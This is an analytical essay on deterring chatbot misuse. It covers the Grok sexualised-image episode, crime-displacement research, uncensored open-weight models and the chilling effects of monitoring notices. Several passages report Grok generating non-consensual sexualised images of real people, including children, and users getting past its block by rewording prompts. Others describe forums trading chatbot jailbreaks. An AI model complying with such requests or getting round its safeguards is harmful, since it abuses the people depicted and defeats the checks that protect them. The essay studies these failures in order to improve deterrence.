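| 28 December | X and xAI begin investigating, and @Grok apologises for a sexualised image of two young girls |
| 31 December | Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shares a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and requests surge |
| 2 January | French authorities open an investigation |
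| 3 January | Musk and X threaten users who make illegal content |
| 8 January | X limits @Grok's images to paying subscribers, and xAI starts blocking sexualised images of real people on @Grok |
| 12 January | The UK regulator Ofcom opens an investigation; Indonesia and Malaysia have blocked Grok |
| 14 January | xAI extends the block to private chats on X and to the separate app and website, and X announces new restrictions |

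Some sources date the paywall to 9 January and the announcement to 15 January, probably because of time zones. In the announcement, which DW quotes, X also promised to stop all users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear wherever that is illegal.

According to xAI, the block on @Grok began on the same day as the paywall, six days before the announcement. Anyone who dated the block from 14 January would attribute some of its effect to the paywall.

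### What X threatened

Musk wrote that people who made illegal content with Grok would face the same penalties as people who uploaded it, and added in another post, "We're not kidding." X's safety account said these penalties included permanent suspension and cooperation with the police. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) criticised the company for blaming users instead of changing Grok.

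The penalties were severe, but the threat covered only "illegal content", and many users could not tell what that meant. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns Grok Users After CSAM Images* describes people asking Musk what counted as illegal and how he would take legal action against users in other countries. Sexual images of children were the clearest case of illegal content, but in the largest estimate they made up less than 1% of the sexualised images. Whether a fake picture of an adult in a bikini was illegal depended on where the user lived.

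Grok's behaviour also undermined the threat. On 6 January, three days after the warning, Fortune (2026) reported that Grok still complied with a plain request to put a woman in a transparent bikini. Users did not have to test the threat themselves, because they could see thousands of strangers get the images they requested without any visible penalty.

### Counting the images

Several groups counted the images, using different methods. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for AI Forensics, examined a sample from before the warning. Conger and colleagues got the total number of @Grok images from an analytics company and used two AI models to classify 525,000 of them, checking a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, classified a random sample with AI assistance, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized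 images* reproduces its figures. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh tracked the @Grok account for 24 hours, as reported in Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). *Grok’d*, by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), counted requests instead of images. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) studied public conversations with Grok after the restrictions.

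| Source | Period | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | 20,000 of about 4.6 million images | 65% sexualised, or about 3 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December–8 January | 4.4 million images | At least 41% sexualised women, or 1.8 million |
| Oh | 24 hours, about 5–6 January | Images posted by @Grok | 6,700 sexualised images an hour |
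| CIR | One hour on 7 January | Requests found by keyword | 1,641 requests |
| AI Forensics | 13–14 January | A sample of images | Under 10% showed people in minimal attire |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February–27 March | 50,041 conversations with a Grok image | About 3% had a sexualised image of a real person |

Sampling error is small in the larger estimates. With a random sample of 20,000, the CCDH's 65% has a margin of error of less than one percentage point. Its estimate of 23,000 images of children is less certain because it rests on 101 images, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Differences in definition matter more than sampling error. The CCDH counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, whether or not they had consented, while the Times's figure covers only women and is deliberately conservative.

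The CCDH's estimate averages about 11,400 sexualised images an hour, Oh found 6,700, and CIR found 1,641 requests. These differences could easily be mistaken for evidence that the warning worked, but CIR's keyword search missed an unknown number of requests, and Oh and the CCDH may have defined "sexualised" differently.

### Did the warning reduce misuse?

The warning did not bring Grok's output back to normal. In the nine days before 31 December, @Grok posted 311,762 images of all kinds, or about 35,000 a day. Oh's figure, from at least two days after the warning, amounts to about 160,000 sexualised images in a single day, more than four times the earlier daily average for all images.

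The warning might still have prevented some misuse. The totals from the Times and the CCDH combine days before and after 3 January, so they cannot show whether requests fell after the warning. The Times also charted Grok's images by day, but that chart includes harmless images, whereas a deterrent would reduce the number of forbidden requests.

Even a good daily count of those requests would be hard to interpret. Musk's bikini picture and the news coverage probably prompted requests from people who would never have thought of the idea, while the French investigation may have scared others off. The Quint traced its first successful request to 17 December and found hundreds by 30 December, so a warning could have slowed the growth without producing a visible fall. Grok was also changing. Copyleaks' *Follow-Up* (2026) noted on 6 January that X seemed to be limiting certain prompts and that users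 were getting around this by rewording them.

### The paywall and the block

Conger and colleagues reported that the number of images fell significantly after 8 January. The paywall and the first block began on the same day, so we can't tell from the total how much each contributed, but two figures from AI Forensics help.

Verified users requested 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. If nobody had subscribed in order to continue, the paywall alone would have removed about 78% of images. The share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to under 10%. The paywall alone would not have changed that share unless subscribers had different tastes from everyone else.

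Of every 100 images before the change, about 53 showed people in minimal attire. The paywall would have left about 12 of those 53, along with about ten other images. The block then had to remove all but one of the 12 to bring the share of minimal-attire images below 10%. On these assumptions, the block stopped about nine in ten of the requests it applied to. Some of the fall may have other causes, such as people getting bored with the trend.

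The calculation measures prevention, not deterrence, because a block reduces the number of images even if everyone keeps asking. Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis after the mid-January changes, but there seems to be no published count of those requests, so it is unclear whether users gave up or kept trying.

In March, X itself claimed only a modest improvement, telling the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" had fallen by about half. The regulator objected that X had not said how many violations there were to begin with, and that the companies had taken more than ten days to introduce technical measures.

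The block also left gaps. On 9 January, CIR took 15 minutes to find two methods users were using to make child abuse images. Later that month, Grok would still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Of the successful requests that Fontana and colleagues found in February and March, only 5% asked for swimwear, while 54% asked for some kind of sexualised outfit. Users may have learned which clothes the block missed, but no comparable breakdown exists from before the block. Fontana and colleagues also caution that their data cannot show whether misuse rose or fell, because all the data date from after the restrictions.

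### Were the users evading safeguards?

X and xAI told the Canadian regulator that "adversarial users" had deliberately got around Grok's safeguards by using innocent-sounding words. They also argued that users are mainly responsible for what they generate. AI Forensics disputes the first claim, reporting that simple, direct requests worked.

The evidence from the first week of January better supports the critics. More than half of the requests in CIR's sample used similar or repeated wording, which suggests that people were copying one another rather than inventing ways around a filter. Fortune's example was also direct. X's description fits some users better after the company began limiting prompts, because disguised wording then became useful.

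This disagreement affects which response made sense. A penalty may be the only thing that stops people who work hard to defeat a safeguard, since they will probably try again after a refusal. But people who copy a popular request because it works may stop when it no longer does.

### Penalties for users

X told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it had suspended users for repeated or egregious violations, such as prompting @Grok for certain types of content, and had reported some of them to the police. The regulator's findings don't include the number of suspensions or police reports. The only figure X supplied was the 126 posts it had removed by 6 March after reports from users in Canada. Irish police had 244 open investigations into Grok images by early March, but these may not lead to penalties.

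Without the number of suspensions, nobody outside the company can tell how risky misuse was for users. But users could see that X was slow to remove even the most clearly illegal material. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still accessible on 15 January, 12 days after the warning.

### Did requests move to Grok's app and website?

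Users who lost access to @Grok's images could still use Grok's website, which the paywall did not cover. According to CIR, people could use the site without logging in, so they had no account to lose. The "Edit Image" button on X took users to the site.

On 19 January, AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, as Euronews (2026) also reported. xAI says it had extended the block to the app and website five days earlier. The block there was either weak or much narrower than the one on @Grok.

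This shows that misuse continued on the website, but not that it had moved there from X. On 7 January, before the paywall, AI Forensics and Wired had already reported explicit images on the site. Outsiders can see a private Grok conversation only if the user shares a link to it, so the 2,000 conversations were probably not typical. To measure a shift, researchers would need the number of forbidden requests on the site before and after 8 January. xAI told the Canadian regulator that it had no reliable way to count harmful images made on the site.

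Even if users had moved to the website, the harm would have changed, because @Grok often posted the altered picture under the woman's own post, where she and her followers could see it. An image made on the site stays private unless the user shares it, which reduces public humiliation but makes the abuse harder to discover.

xAI later restricted the app and website further, including by ending image generation for free users in the Imagine tab. In June the Privacy Commissioner of Canada concluded that the companies had still not shown that their safeguards worked.

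### Comparing the threat with the refusal

The earlier model of the decision to try again shows why a severe threat can fail while a tool complies. A user tries if pB − c is greater than the expected penalty, qS. In the table, the effort c is still 0.5 and the penalty S is still 20. The value of the image, B, is 10 for a keen user and 1 for a casual user who is just joining in a trend. The chances of success, p, are illustrative.

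| User | Chance of success | pB − c | Believed risk of a penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keen, Grok complies | 95% | 9.0 | 45% |
| Casual, Grok complies | 95% | 0.45 | 2.25% |
| Keen, Grok usually refuses | 10% | 0.5 | 2.5% |
| Casual, Grok usually refuses | 10% | −0.4 | None |

In this model, only a risk of punishment of about 45% would have deterred the keen user while Grok complied, and nothing on X made so high a risk believable. The casual user would have stopped at just over 2%, so the warning could have worked on people who were copying a trend, had they believed it applied to them. Reliable refusals stop the casual user without any threat and reduce the risk needed to deter the keen user from 45% to 2.5%, so a threat works much better when added to a refusal than when used instead of one.

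Events on X are consistent with this, but they were not a clean test of a refusal without a threat. After the block, Grok mostly ignored forbidden requests without giving a warning or an explanation, but the threat of 3 January remained in force and X was suspending some accounts. The paywall also made users easier to identify. Like others, CIR is angry at X for turning abuse into a paid feature, but it points out that banned subscribers have more trouble coming back because a new subscription usually requires billing details.

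X does not seem to have made full use of that advantage. Fontana and colleagues traced their 1,526 confirmed cases to 839 users, and 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56% of the cases. The nine most active accounts, which X could have reviewed by hand in an afternoon, were responsible for a fifth of the cases, or about 34 each, and the study covered only a sample of public conversations.

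## Whether deterred users move to other tools

A company can count misuse attempts only on its own service. If the count falls after it rewrites its refusals, some users may have given up, and others may have taken the same request to another tool. The company has some chance of noticing users who persist by opening a second account on its service. Criminologists have debated this problem for decades, and one of their clearest examples is a sign whose wording seemed to work.

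### Eyes above the bike racks

Newcastle University was losing more than 50 bicycles a year to thieves. In May 2011, Nettle, Nott and Bateson put up signs at three places on campus where theft was especially high (*‘Cycle Thieves, We Are Watching You’*, 2012). Each sign showed a man's staring eyes, the words "Cycle Thieves: We Are Watching You" and the logo of the local police. Cameras and patrols did not change. The table shows reported thefts in the year before and the year after.

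| Racks | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With signs | 39 | 15 | −62% |
| Without signs | 31 | 51 | +65% |
| Whole campus | 70 | 68 | −3% |

(The campus total for the second year includes two thefts with no recorded location.)

The signs' effect did not appear to fade, with eight thefts beside them in the first six months and seven in the next six. But the campus as a whole was hardly any safer. Of the 51 thefts elsewhere, 21 happened at 14 places with no thefts the year before, many of them within a few hundred metres of a sign.

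Nettle and colleagues did not choose the three places at random, and places chosen for a bad record tend to improve anyway. This tendency can explain only a little of the fall in thefts. The three places usually accounted for just under half of the thefts on campus, so a return to their usual share would have left them with about 33 thefts rather than the actual 15.

The Conversation's *Did the eyes really stare down bicycle crime in Newcastle?* raises the possibility that careful owners with good locks moved their bicycles to the racks with signs, leaving easier targets elsewhere. Thefts would then have shifted even if no thief read the signs. The article also notes that nobody tested a plain sign, so any effect could have come from the eyes, the words or the police logo.

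Displacement can make a deterrent look more effective than it is. Nettle and colleagues compared the two sets of racks with an odds ratio, (39 × 51)/(15 × 31) = 4.28, higher than the ratio for any of the 41 camera schemes in a review they cite. If thefts at the other racks had stayed at 31, the ratio would have been only 2.6. They acknowledge that a theft that moves counts twice, as a fall at one set of racks and a rise at the other. An AI company that judged its refusals against a rival's misuse figures would also count displaced misuse twice.

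Random assignment doesn't show whether deterred users stop or move to another tool. Chernoff (2021), in *The new normal of web camera theft on campus during COVID-19*, randomly put anti-theft signs in 52 classrooms at an American university and left another 52 without. Thieves took five cameras from the rooms with signs and 14 from the rest. The signs may have prevented about nine thefts, or they may have prevented none and only moved four or five to rooms without signs, if thieves would have taken 19 cameras anyway. A trial of refusal messages has a similar limitation, because researchers can't track users who leave for another service.

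### Has anyone repeated the result?

No repeat of the bike-rack experiment seems to have been published. The university later put signs at all its racks, and Newcastle University's *Watching eyes reduce bike theft* (2013) mentions a planned trial by the British Transport Police, but no results from either seem to have appeared. Results from signs at every rack would have shown whether the thieves gave up or stole bikes off campus instead.

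Researchers have tested pictures of eyes many times in other settings, with mixed results. The magazine The Psychologist reports two meta-analyses, of 26 and 27 experiments, that found no effect on generosity. In *No effect of ‘watching eyes’*, Rotella, Sparks and colleagues (2021) asked students to divide $10 with a stranger. Students who saw eyes on the screen gave no more than the others and did not feel more watched.

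In *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, Nettle (2022) replies that people in a laboratory already know someone is observing them, so a picture of eyes adds little. He expects such pictures to matter where people believe they are alone, and knows of no failed replication under those conditions. *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?* (Dear, Dutton and Fox, 2019) supports his view for antisocial behaviour, reporting a 35% reduction across 15 experiments.

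The dispute is mostly about whether a photograph can make people feel watched, so it matters less for chatbots, where a monitoring notice tells users in words that they are being watched. But the possibility raised in Newcastle, that a believable warning protects only the place where it is posted, still applies to chatbots.

### How often crime moves

Displacement as complete as Newcastle's is unusual. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention. Many evaluations tested for several kinds of displacement, giving 572 tests in all. A POP Center guide for police breaks the tests down by type.

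| What could change | Tests | Found displacement | Found diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Type of offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (35%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

Roughly half of the tests found neither displacement nor diffusion of benefits. In the 13 studies with suitable data, fewer offences moved to nearby places, on average, than the measure prevented. Later work on policing had similar results. *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) found that displacement was "far from inevitable" and that diffusion was more likely.

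These results are encouraging for street crime but are weaker evidence about chatbots. Two thirds of the diffusion in the table is geographical, as when burglars also avoid the streets next to a patrolled one. Displacement appeared in 28% of the 300 non-geographical tests, and diffusion in only 17%. A refused user who tries another model is changing method rather than location, and only 49 tests covered changes of method.

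Diffusion in AI would mean that a refusal from one chatbot deterred people from asking others. This could happen if users assumed that all chatbots had the same rules. But participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment did not generalise from one refusal even to the rest of the same system.

The POP Center also warns that researchers may miss displacement when offenders move to places for which there is no data, or switch to offences that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud. Researchers would likewise have no data on users who switch to a model running on their own computers.

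### Who switches

Motivation is one of the three factors the POP Center uses to predict displacement. Career criminals and people who offend for money or to feed an addiction tend to look for another way to offend. Opportunists and people acting on emotion more often stop once their situation changes. A man who wants to read his former partner's messages is probably acting on emotion, unlike a fraudster who needs a chatbot's help every day.

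Whether deterred users move to another tool also depends on how familiar and how close the alternatives are. Burglars stick to areas they know, because a strange neighbourhood means more risk and more effort. Unfamiliarity is much less of a barrier to switching chatbots, because nearly all of them have the same text box, and users can take their skills and even their prompts straight to the next one.

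The earlier model of the decision to try again can also be used to estimate the value of switching tools. Suppose a downloaded AI model always complies, with no risk of a sanction, but its answers are worth only 60% as much as the original chatbot's. Setting it up takes effort valued at 2, four times that of a retry. Switching is then worth 6 − 2 = +4 to a keen user (B = 10) and 0.6 − 2 = −1.4 to a casual user (B = 1), so the casual user gives up.

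If a rival chatbot would answer 80% of such requests as well as the original, with no more effort than a retry and a negligible risk of a penalty, the casual user's expected gain is 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3, so they switch. Casual misuse may therefore depend less on specialised "uncensored" tools than on whether other mainstream chatbots also refuse.

Wording could affect where people go as well as whether they stop. Nettle and colleagues suspect that thieves moved elsewhere because the signs implied surveillance of one particular spot. "We review conversations on this service" similarly gives users a reason to avoid this service in particular, whereas "Reading someone's messages without permission may be illegal" applies to every tool. A refusal that states the law or the harm should therefore displace fewer people than one that only mentions monitoring, though no experiment seems to have compared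 them.

### Tools that do not refuse

Some AI developers let anyone download their models, and people can remove the refusals from these models. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having no safeguards in July 2026, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 8,164 repackaged copies, so deleting an original rarely removes it from circulation. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications built on these models. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious, and the rest could serve good or bad purposes.

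New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Their growth sped up several months before growth in new models did, at about the time that installing them became easier. This fits the idea that whether users switch depends on how much effort it takes, although the figures count software projects, not users.

Download counts can be a misleading measure of demand. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models, of which 25 had more than a million downloads each. The most popular, with over 19 million, is an ordinary base model that its developer released without moderation, and people download it for many reasons. Lin and colleagues found only 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums.

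Demand is easier to see for "nudify" services, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) reports over 40 million unique visitors a month to their websites, with 9 million to the largest. Direct visits made up just over half of the traffic to the top ten, which suggests that many visitors already knew the sites and had not just come from a chatbot's refusal. Graphika's *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, which covers August 2025 to March 2026, calls the services "tenacious and adaptive" in the face of regulation and moderation.

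If the restrictions on Grok in January 2026 led users to move to nudify sites, traffic to those sites should have jumped in the following weeks. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports more than 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025, up 4% in six months. ISD's later figure counts visitors instead of visits and covers more sites, so comparing the two can't show whether traffic jumped. Monthly figures could show this, but nobody seems to have published them.

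### What criminals think of the alternatives

The closest thing to direct evidence of switching comes from cybercrime forums. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) studied discussions on these forums and found that users had little good to say about the "dark AI" tools sold to criminals. From early 2024 they talked less about these tools and more about getting round the safeguards of mainstream chatbots. After late 2024 users found this frustrating too, because methods were harder to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Discussion then moved towards models that run offline, which users found slower and far less capable.

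Better safeguards apparently pushed some people to other tools, which they disliked. Forum posts can't show how many others gave up, since people who lose interest have little reason to post.

Sellers still see a market among frustrated users. In September 2026 the security company Sophos described a subscription service advertised on a hacking forum. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reports that it was offered as a substitute for getting round those chatbots' safeguards. Such a service may not be a separate tool. The security firm ThreatDown found that one chatbot marketed to criminals was resold access to Grok (Todd, 2026, *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*).

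The forum users' complaints about quality may also be going out of date. Stokel-Walker quotes George Kurtz, head of the security company CrowdStrike, saying that downloadable models are "getting almost as good as frontier models". Kurtz sells protection against attacks, but tests that Stokel-Walker also cites give his claim some support. In those tests, GLM-5.3, one of these models, produced working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts.

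The best downloadable models need far more computing power than most people have at home. According to 10a Labs, 41% of the uncensored models it catalogued are a size that suits laptops and consumer graphics cards. A well-funded group can probably now switch with little loss, while a lone amateur still gets a noticeably worse assistant or has to pay a stranger for access to a better one.

### Of 100 refused users

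None of this evidence shows what share of refused users switch tools, so the following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose a new refusal message stops 40 of 100 refused users from each making one more attempt on the same tool, and 15 of those 40 take the request to another tool.

| The other tool | Switchers who get what they want | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Always complies | 15 | 25 |
| Is weaker, and gives usable help 60% of the time | 9 | 31 |
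| Is also slow to set up, so five of the 15 give up first | 6 | 34 |

Even with a perfect substitute, the message prevents 25 attempts. To cancel the benefit entirely, all 40 would have to switch.

But deterring an attempt prevents harm only if the attempt would have succeeded. If the other tool always complies, the message causes 15 successes there. It prevents four if 10% of the 40 would eventually have got an answer from the original chatbot, and 26 if 65% would have. It therefore reduces total successes only if that share is above 37.5% (15/40).

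Frightening people away from a well-protected chatbot could therefore make things worse. The harm would be smaller in practice, because some people who stayed and kept failing would have switched later anyway. Still, this possibility weakens the result of the Grok calculation, in which adding a threat to a reliable refusal appeared to have only benefits because users were assumed to have no other tool to turn to.

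Counting people rather than requests also overstates the message's effect if the most active users are the most likely to switch. Suppose each of the 25 who gave up would have made one request a month, and each of the 15 switchers makes ten. Then 150 of the 175 monthly requests are still made, and the message has prevented only 14%. Such a pattern is plausible, since a minority of users accounted for most of the confirmed cases in Fontana and colleagues' study of Grok.

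### A worse tool, out of sight

One view is that pushing a determined user towards a worse tool is still a gain, because he spends time finding and learning it, makes more mistakes and may pay for something that doesn't work. Alan Woodward, a security researcher quoted by Stokel-Walker, distinguishes between determined criminals, who could remove a model's safeguards themselves, and offering such models to everyone. Each extra step filters out some of the people with less skill or patience.

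One drawback of deterring a user is that if he moves to another tool, the company can no longer see what he asks for. While he stays on its service, it can link his requests, close his account or tell the police. OpenAI's referrals over possible violence all depended on people revealing something to ChatGPT. A model on his own computer will not report him, and if someone has removed its refusals, it is less likely to suggest a helpline. The company also learns less about new kinds of misuse, which makes it harder to improve its filters.

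Whether moving a user to a weaker tool is worth losing sight of him depends on how much the crime relies on AI. Someone planning a stabbing hardly needs a chatbot, so moving him to a worse one achieves almost nothing, and losing the warning signs could lead to a death. Someone trying to make a chemical weapon or complex malware may need a lot of expert help, so the quality of the substitute matters much more. The value of visibility also depends on what the company does with it. For example, OpenAI could see the Tumbler Ridge killer's first account but did not call the police.

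Visibility matters little for the man with the phone request, because no company is likely to refer him to the police over one question. The effort of switching matters more, because if he has to spend an evening installing a clumsier model, he may calm down before it works.

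## What monitoring notices do to legitimate users

A notice that a company monitors its chatbot may send a man who wants to read his former partner's messages to another tool. It may also deter a support worker from asking how to find spyware on a client's phone. Logs don't record the questions people decide not to ask, so researchers have mostly studied this effect indirectly, by looking at what people stopped reading after news about surveillance.

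### Wikipedia after the 2013 revelations

On 6 June 2013, newspapers began publishing leaked documents about how the US National Security Agency collected data from internet companies. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) tested whether people then avoided Wikipedia articles that might interest the agency. He chose 48 English-language articles, such as those on dirty bombs and suicide attacks, by matching them to terrorism keywords that the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. He tracked their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014.

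The average fell from 2.78 million views a month before June 2013 to 2.25 million afterwards, or about 19%. Because views could have been changing anyway, Penney also fitted a model that allows a different trend on each side of the revelations:

views = a + bt + cA + ds

Here t is the number of months since the study began, A is 0 before the revelations and 1 after them, and s is the number of months since they happened. The immediate change is c, and the change in the monthly trend is d. Penney left out the article on Hamas because two wars in Gaza had greatly increased its readership. For the other 47 articles, c was about −694,000 views, or just under 25% of May's total. The trend went from a gain of 41,000 views a month to a loss of 26,000.

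Views across English Wikipedia fell by about 15% in the same month, so at most ten percentage points of the drop for terrorism articles were specific to that topic. Penney also compared the more sensitive terrorism articles with 25 articles on domestic security, mostly about government agencies. Views of the terrorism articles fell by 26%, while views of the domestic security articles showed no reliable change.

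### Did readers leave before the news broke?

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, used this research in a lawsuit against the NSA. Salzberg (2019), a statistician the government hired to answer it, points out in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* that views peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May, before the leaks became public. The Boston Marathon bombing on 15 April may explain the peak. A model with a single turning point in June will make a decline that started earlier look like an effect of the revelations.

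Salzberg also objects that the data left out mobile phones, whose share of Wikipedia's traffic rose from about 12% to 32% during the study. If total readership had stayed constant, that shift would have cut the recorded views by 23%. But the decline would have been gradual and would have affected the comparison articles too, so the shift explains the downward trend better than the sudden drop. Part of the drop may be seasonal, since students use Wikipedia less in summer and Penney's model doesn't correct for that.

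Penney (2019), in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, replied that Salzberg had picked articles such as "Iran" and "Nigeria", which survey respondents had rated much less sensitive than the rest. For the 23 most sensitive articles, the fall in June was statistically significant. That answer is reasonable if fear caused the fall, but it makes the Boston problem worse, because the most sensitive articles included those on car bombs and improvised explosive devices, which people would look up after a bombing. The article on ammonium nitrate, an ingredient in some bombs, had 138,000 views in April. Penney showed that the article's views still fitted his account if he replaced that number with the average for March and May, about 49,000. Salzberg objects that the April views were real and that statisticians replace only errors in this way.

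According to DatacenterDynamics' *Judge dismisses Wikimedia case against NSA over Upstream surveillance*, the judge set Penney's analysis aside without settling the argument, because the data ended in August 2014 and concerned NSA surveillance in general, while the lawsuit was about one programme.

The Wikipedia data are consistent with a modest chilling effect, but also with readers losing interest after the Boston Marathon bombing. They don't show a permanent effect. Salzberg's figures, roughly adjusted for mobile use, put views in 2015 and 2016 at or above their earlier level. Penney later wrote of "clear and compelling evidence" in *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, which is more than the data can support.

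### Searches for sensitive words

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker looked for the same effect in Google searches. They tracked 282 search terms during 2013 in the United States and ten of its main trading partners, and asked almost 6,000 people to rate how likely a term was to get someone into trouble with the government or a friend. They also checked their results against the amount of news coverage, which Penney's main model did not include.

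The estimated fall in searches has changed between versions of *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*. Tucker's summary, which Wittes (2014) published as *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, gives a fall of about 5% in US searches for government-sensitive terms. The 2015 version of the paper gives a fall of roughly 10% for the terms most likely to cause trouble with the government. Salzberg notes that a 2017 version, which adjusts for more variables, appears to find a smaller effect that is not statistically significant. An effect of a few percent seems plausible, though zero is hard to rule out.

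Outside the United States, people also searched less for personally sensitive terms such as "eating disorder". Fear of surveillance may therefore spread to subjects that are unlikely to interest spy agencies. If so, a chatbot's notice about violence or crime could also discourage people from asking about their health.

Some of the missing searches may have moved to other services. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises more privacy, had only 0.4% as much traffic as Google at the end of 2013. But sensitive searches are a small share of all searches, and people worried about surveillance would be the most likely to switch.

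Survey evidence is mixed. Penney (2017), in *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, asked more than 1,200 American adults how they would react to hypothetical situations. They said government surveillance and a legal notice addressed to them personally would deter them most. In a Slate article about the survey, *Whose Speech Is Chilled by Surveillance?* (2017), he reports that women and younger people were more affected. But these were only predictions, and people who believe they are actually being watched often say they haven't changed their behaviour. Keller, in *The Chilling Effect Is Real*, cites a 2007 survey of Muslim Americans in which 71% believed that Muslims' internet use was monitored, yet 89% said they had not changed their own behaviour.

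### When someone else can read the chat

In *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) surveyed 245 people and interviewed 36 in South Korea who shared a paid AI account, usually for ChatGPT. They report that users who knew others could see their chats "subtly adjusted their behavior". A chat history can reveal more than a list of films someone has watched, because it shows how a person thinks through a problem and feels about it.

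The study didn't measure how many questions people left unasked and had no comparison group with private accounts. It also concerns being seen by people who share the account, not by the company that runs it. Embarrassment in front of a flatmate may be stronger than unease about a stranger who reviews flagged chats, but the company can close the account or call the police.

Many users may not know that company staff can read their chats. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared the policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in February 2026. All five companies reserve the right to have people read conversations, but only Gemini warned users of this in the interface. Christakis also cites a study in which 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks of chatbots.

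Christakis writes that uncertainty about confidentiality makes some users censor themselves and others reveal too much, but he did not measure either effect. If most people have never read the policies, the chilling effect so far may be small, and a prominent new notice could surprise people, as the 2013 leaks did.

In August 2025, OpenAI said that it may refer threats against others to the police, which surprised and angered some users. Their angry posts don't show whether anyone stopped asking about their health or legal problems, since some people who complain about a policy keep using the product as before. OpenAI could check by comparing the number of such questions before and after the statement, but, like Penney, it would have to separate the effect of the announcement from that of everything else that happened that month.

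A randomised trial would avoid this. A company could show a monitoring notice to half its users and count how many questions each half asks about subjects such as medicine, sex, law and computer security. If the users who saw the notice asked fewer, the notice would be the likely cause. The company would still have to work out how many of the missing questions were legitimate, but for most of these subjects nearly all would be.

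### Eleven honest requests for each misuse attempt

A company can avoid alarming everybody by warning only people whose requests look suspicious, but how well this works depends on how rare misuse is. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are misuse attempts, and a detector catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It would flag 900 misuse attempts and 9,990 of the 999,000 legitimate requests. If every flag triggered a threatening message, about 11 legitimate requests would get one for each misuse attempt that did.

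| Misuse attempts per million requests | Honest requests wrongly flagged | Misuse attempts flagged | Honest requests flagged | Honest requests per misuse attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 111 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 11 |

Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% would mean flagging about one honest request for each misuse attempt caught. Catching more misuse hardly helps, because at a 1% error rate even a detector that caught all 1,000 attempts would flag ten honest requests for each one. The rarer the misuse, the more honest requests are flagged per attempt caught, so warnings about rarer crimes need more accurate detectors.

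Human review can also improve the ratio. Suppose staff check every flagged request before anyone receives a warning, and confirm 90% of the real misuse attempts and 5% of the false alarms. The warning then reaches 810 misuse attempts and about 500 honest requests. But staff have to read 9,990 honest requests, so more people have a stranger read what they wrote, even though fewer get a frightening message. The warning also arrives later, perhaps after the user has tried again several times.

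### Who gets the false alarms

Some honest users get more false alarms than others. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes will almost never trigger a filter for spyware. A support worker might ask 20 questions about spyware a month, and if the filter wrongly flags 5% of them, she has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm each month. A company that closes accounts after three warnings would close hers after 60 questions on average, or about three months. Rules against repeat offenders are therefore hard on people who regularly ask about the same subject for work.

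Security researchers have the same problem, because they need to discuss attacks to prevent them. They are more able than most people to install a model that never refuses, so a warning may hurt the chatbot company more than it hurts them. Novelists can usually write around a missing detail, but they may be unusually sensitive to surveillance. Marthews and Tucker cite a survey by the writers' organisation PEN in which 28% of the members who responded said they had censored themselves after the 2013 surveillance revelations, though worried writers were perhaps the most likely to respond.

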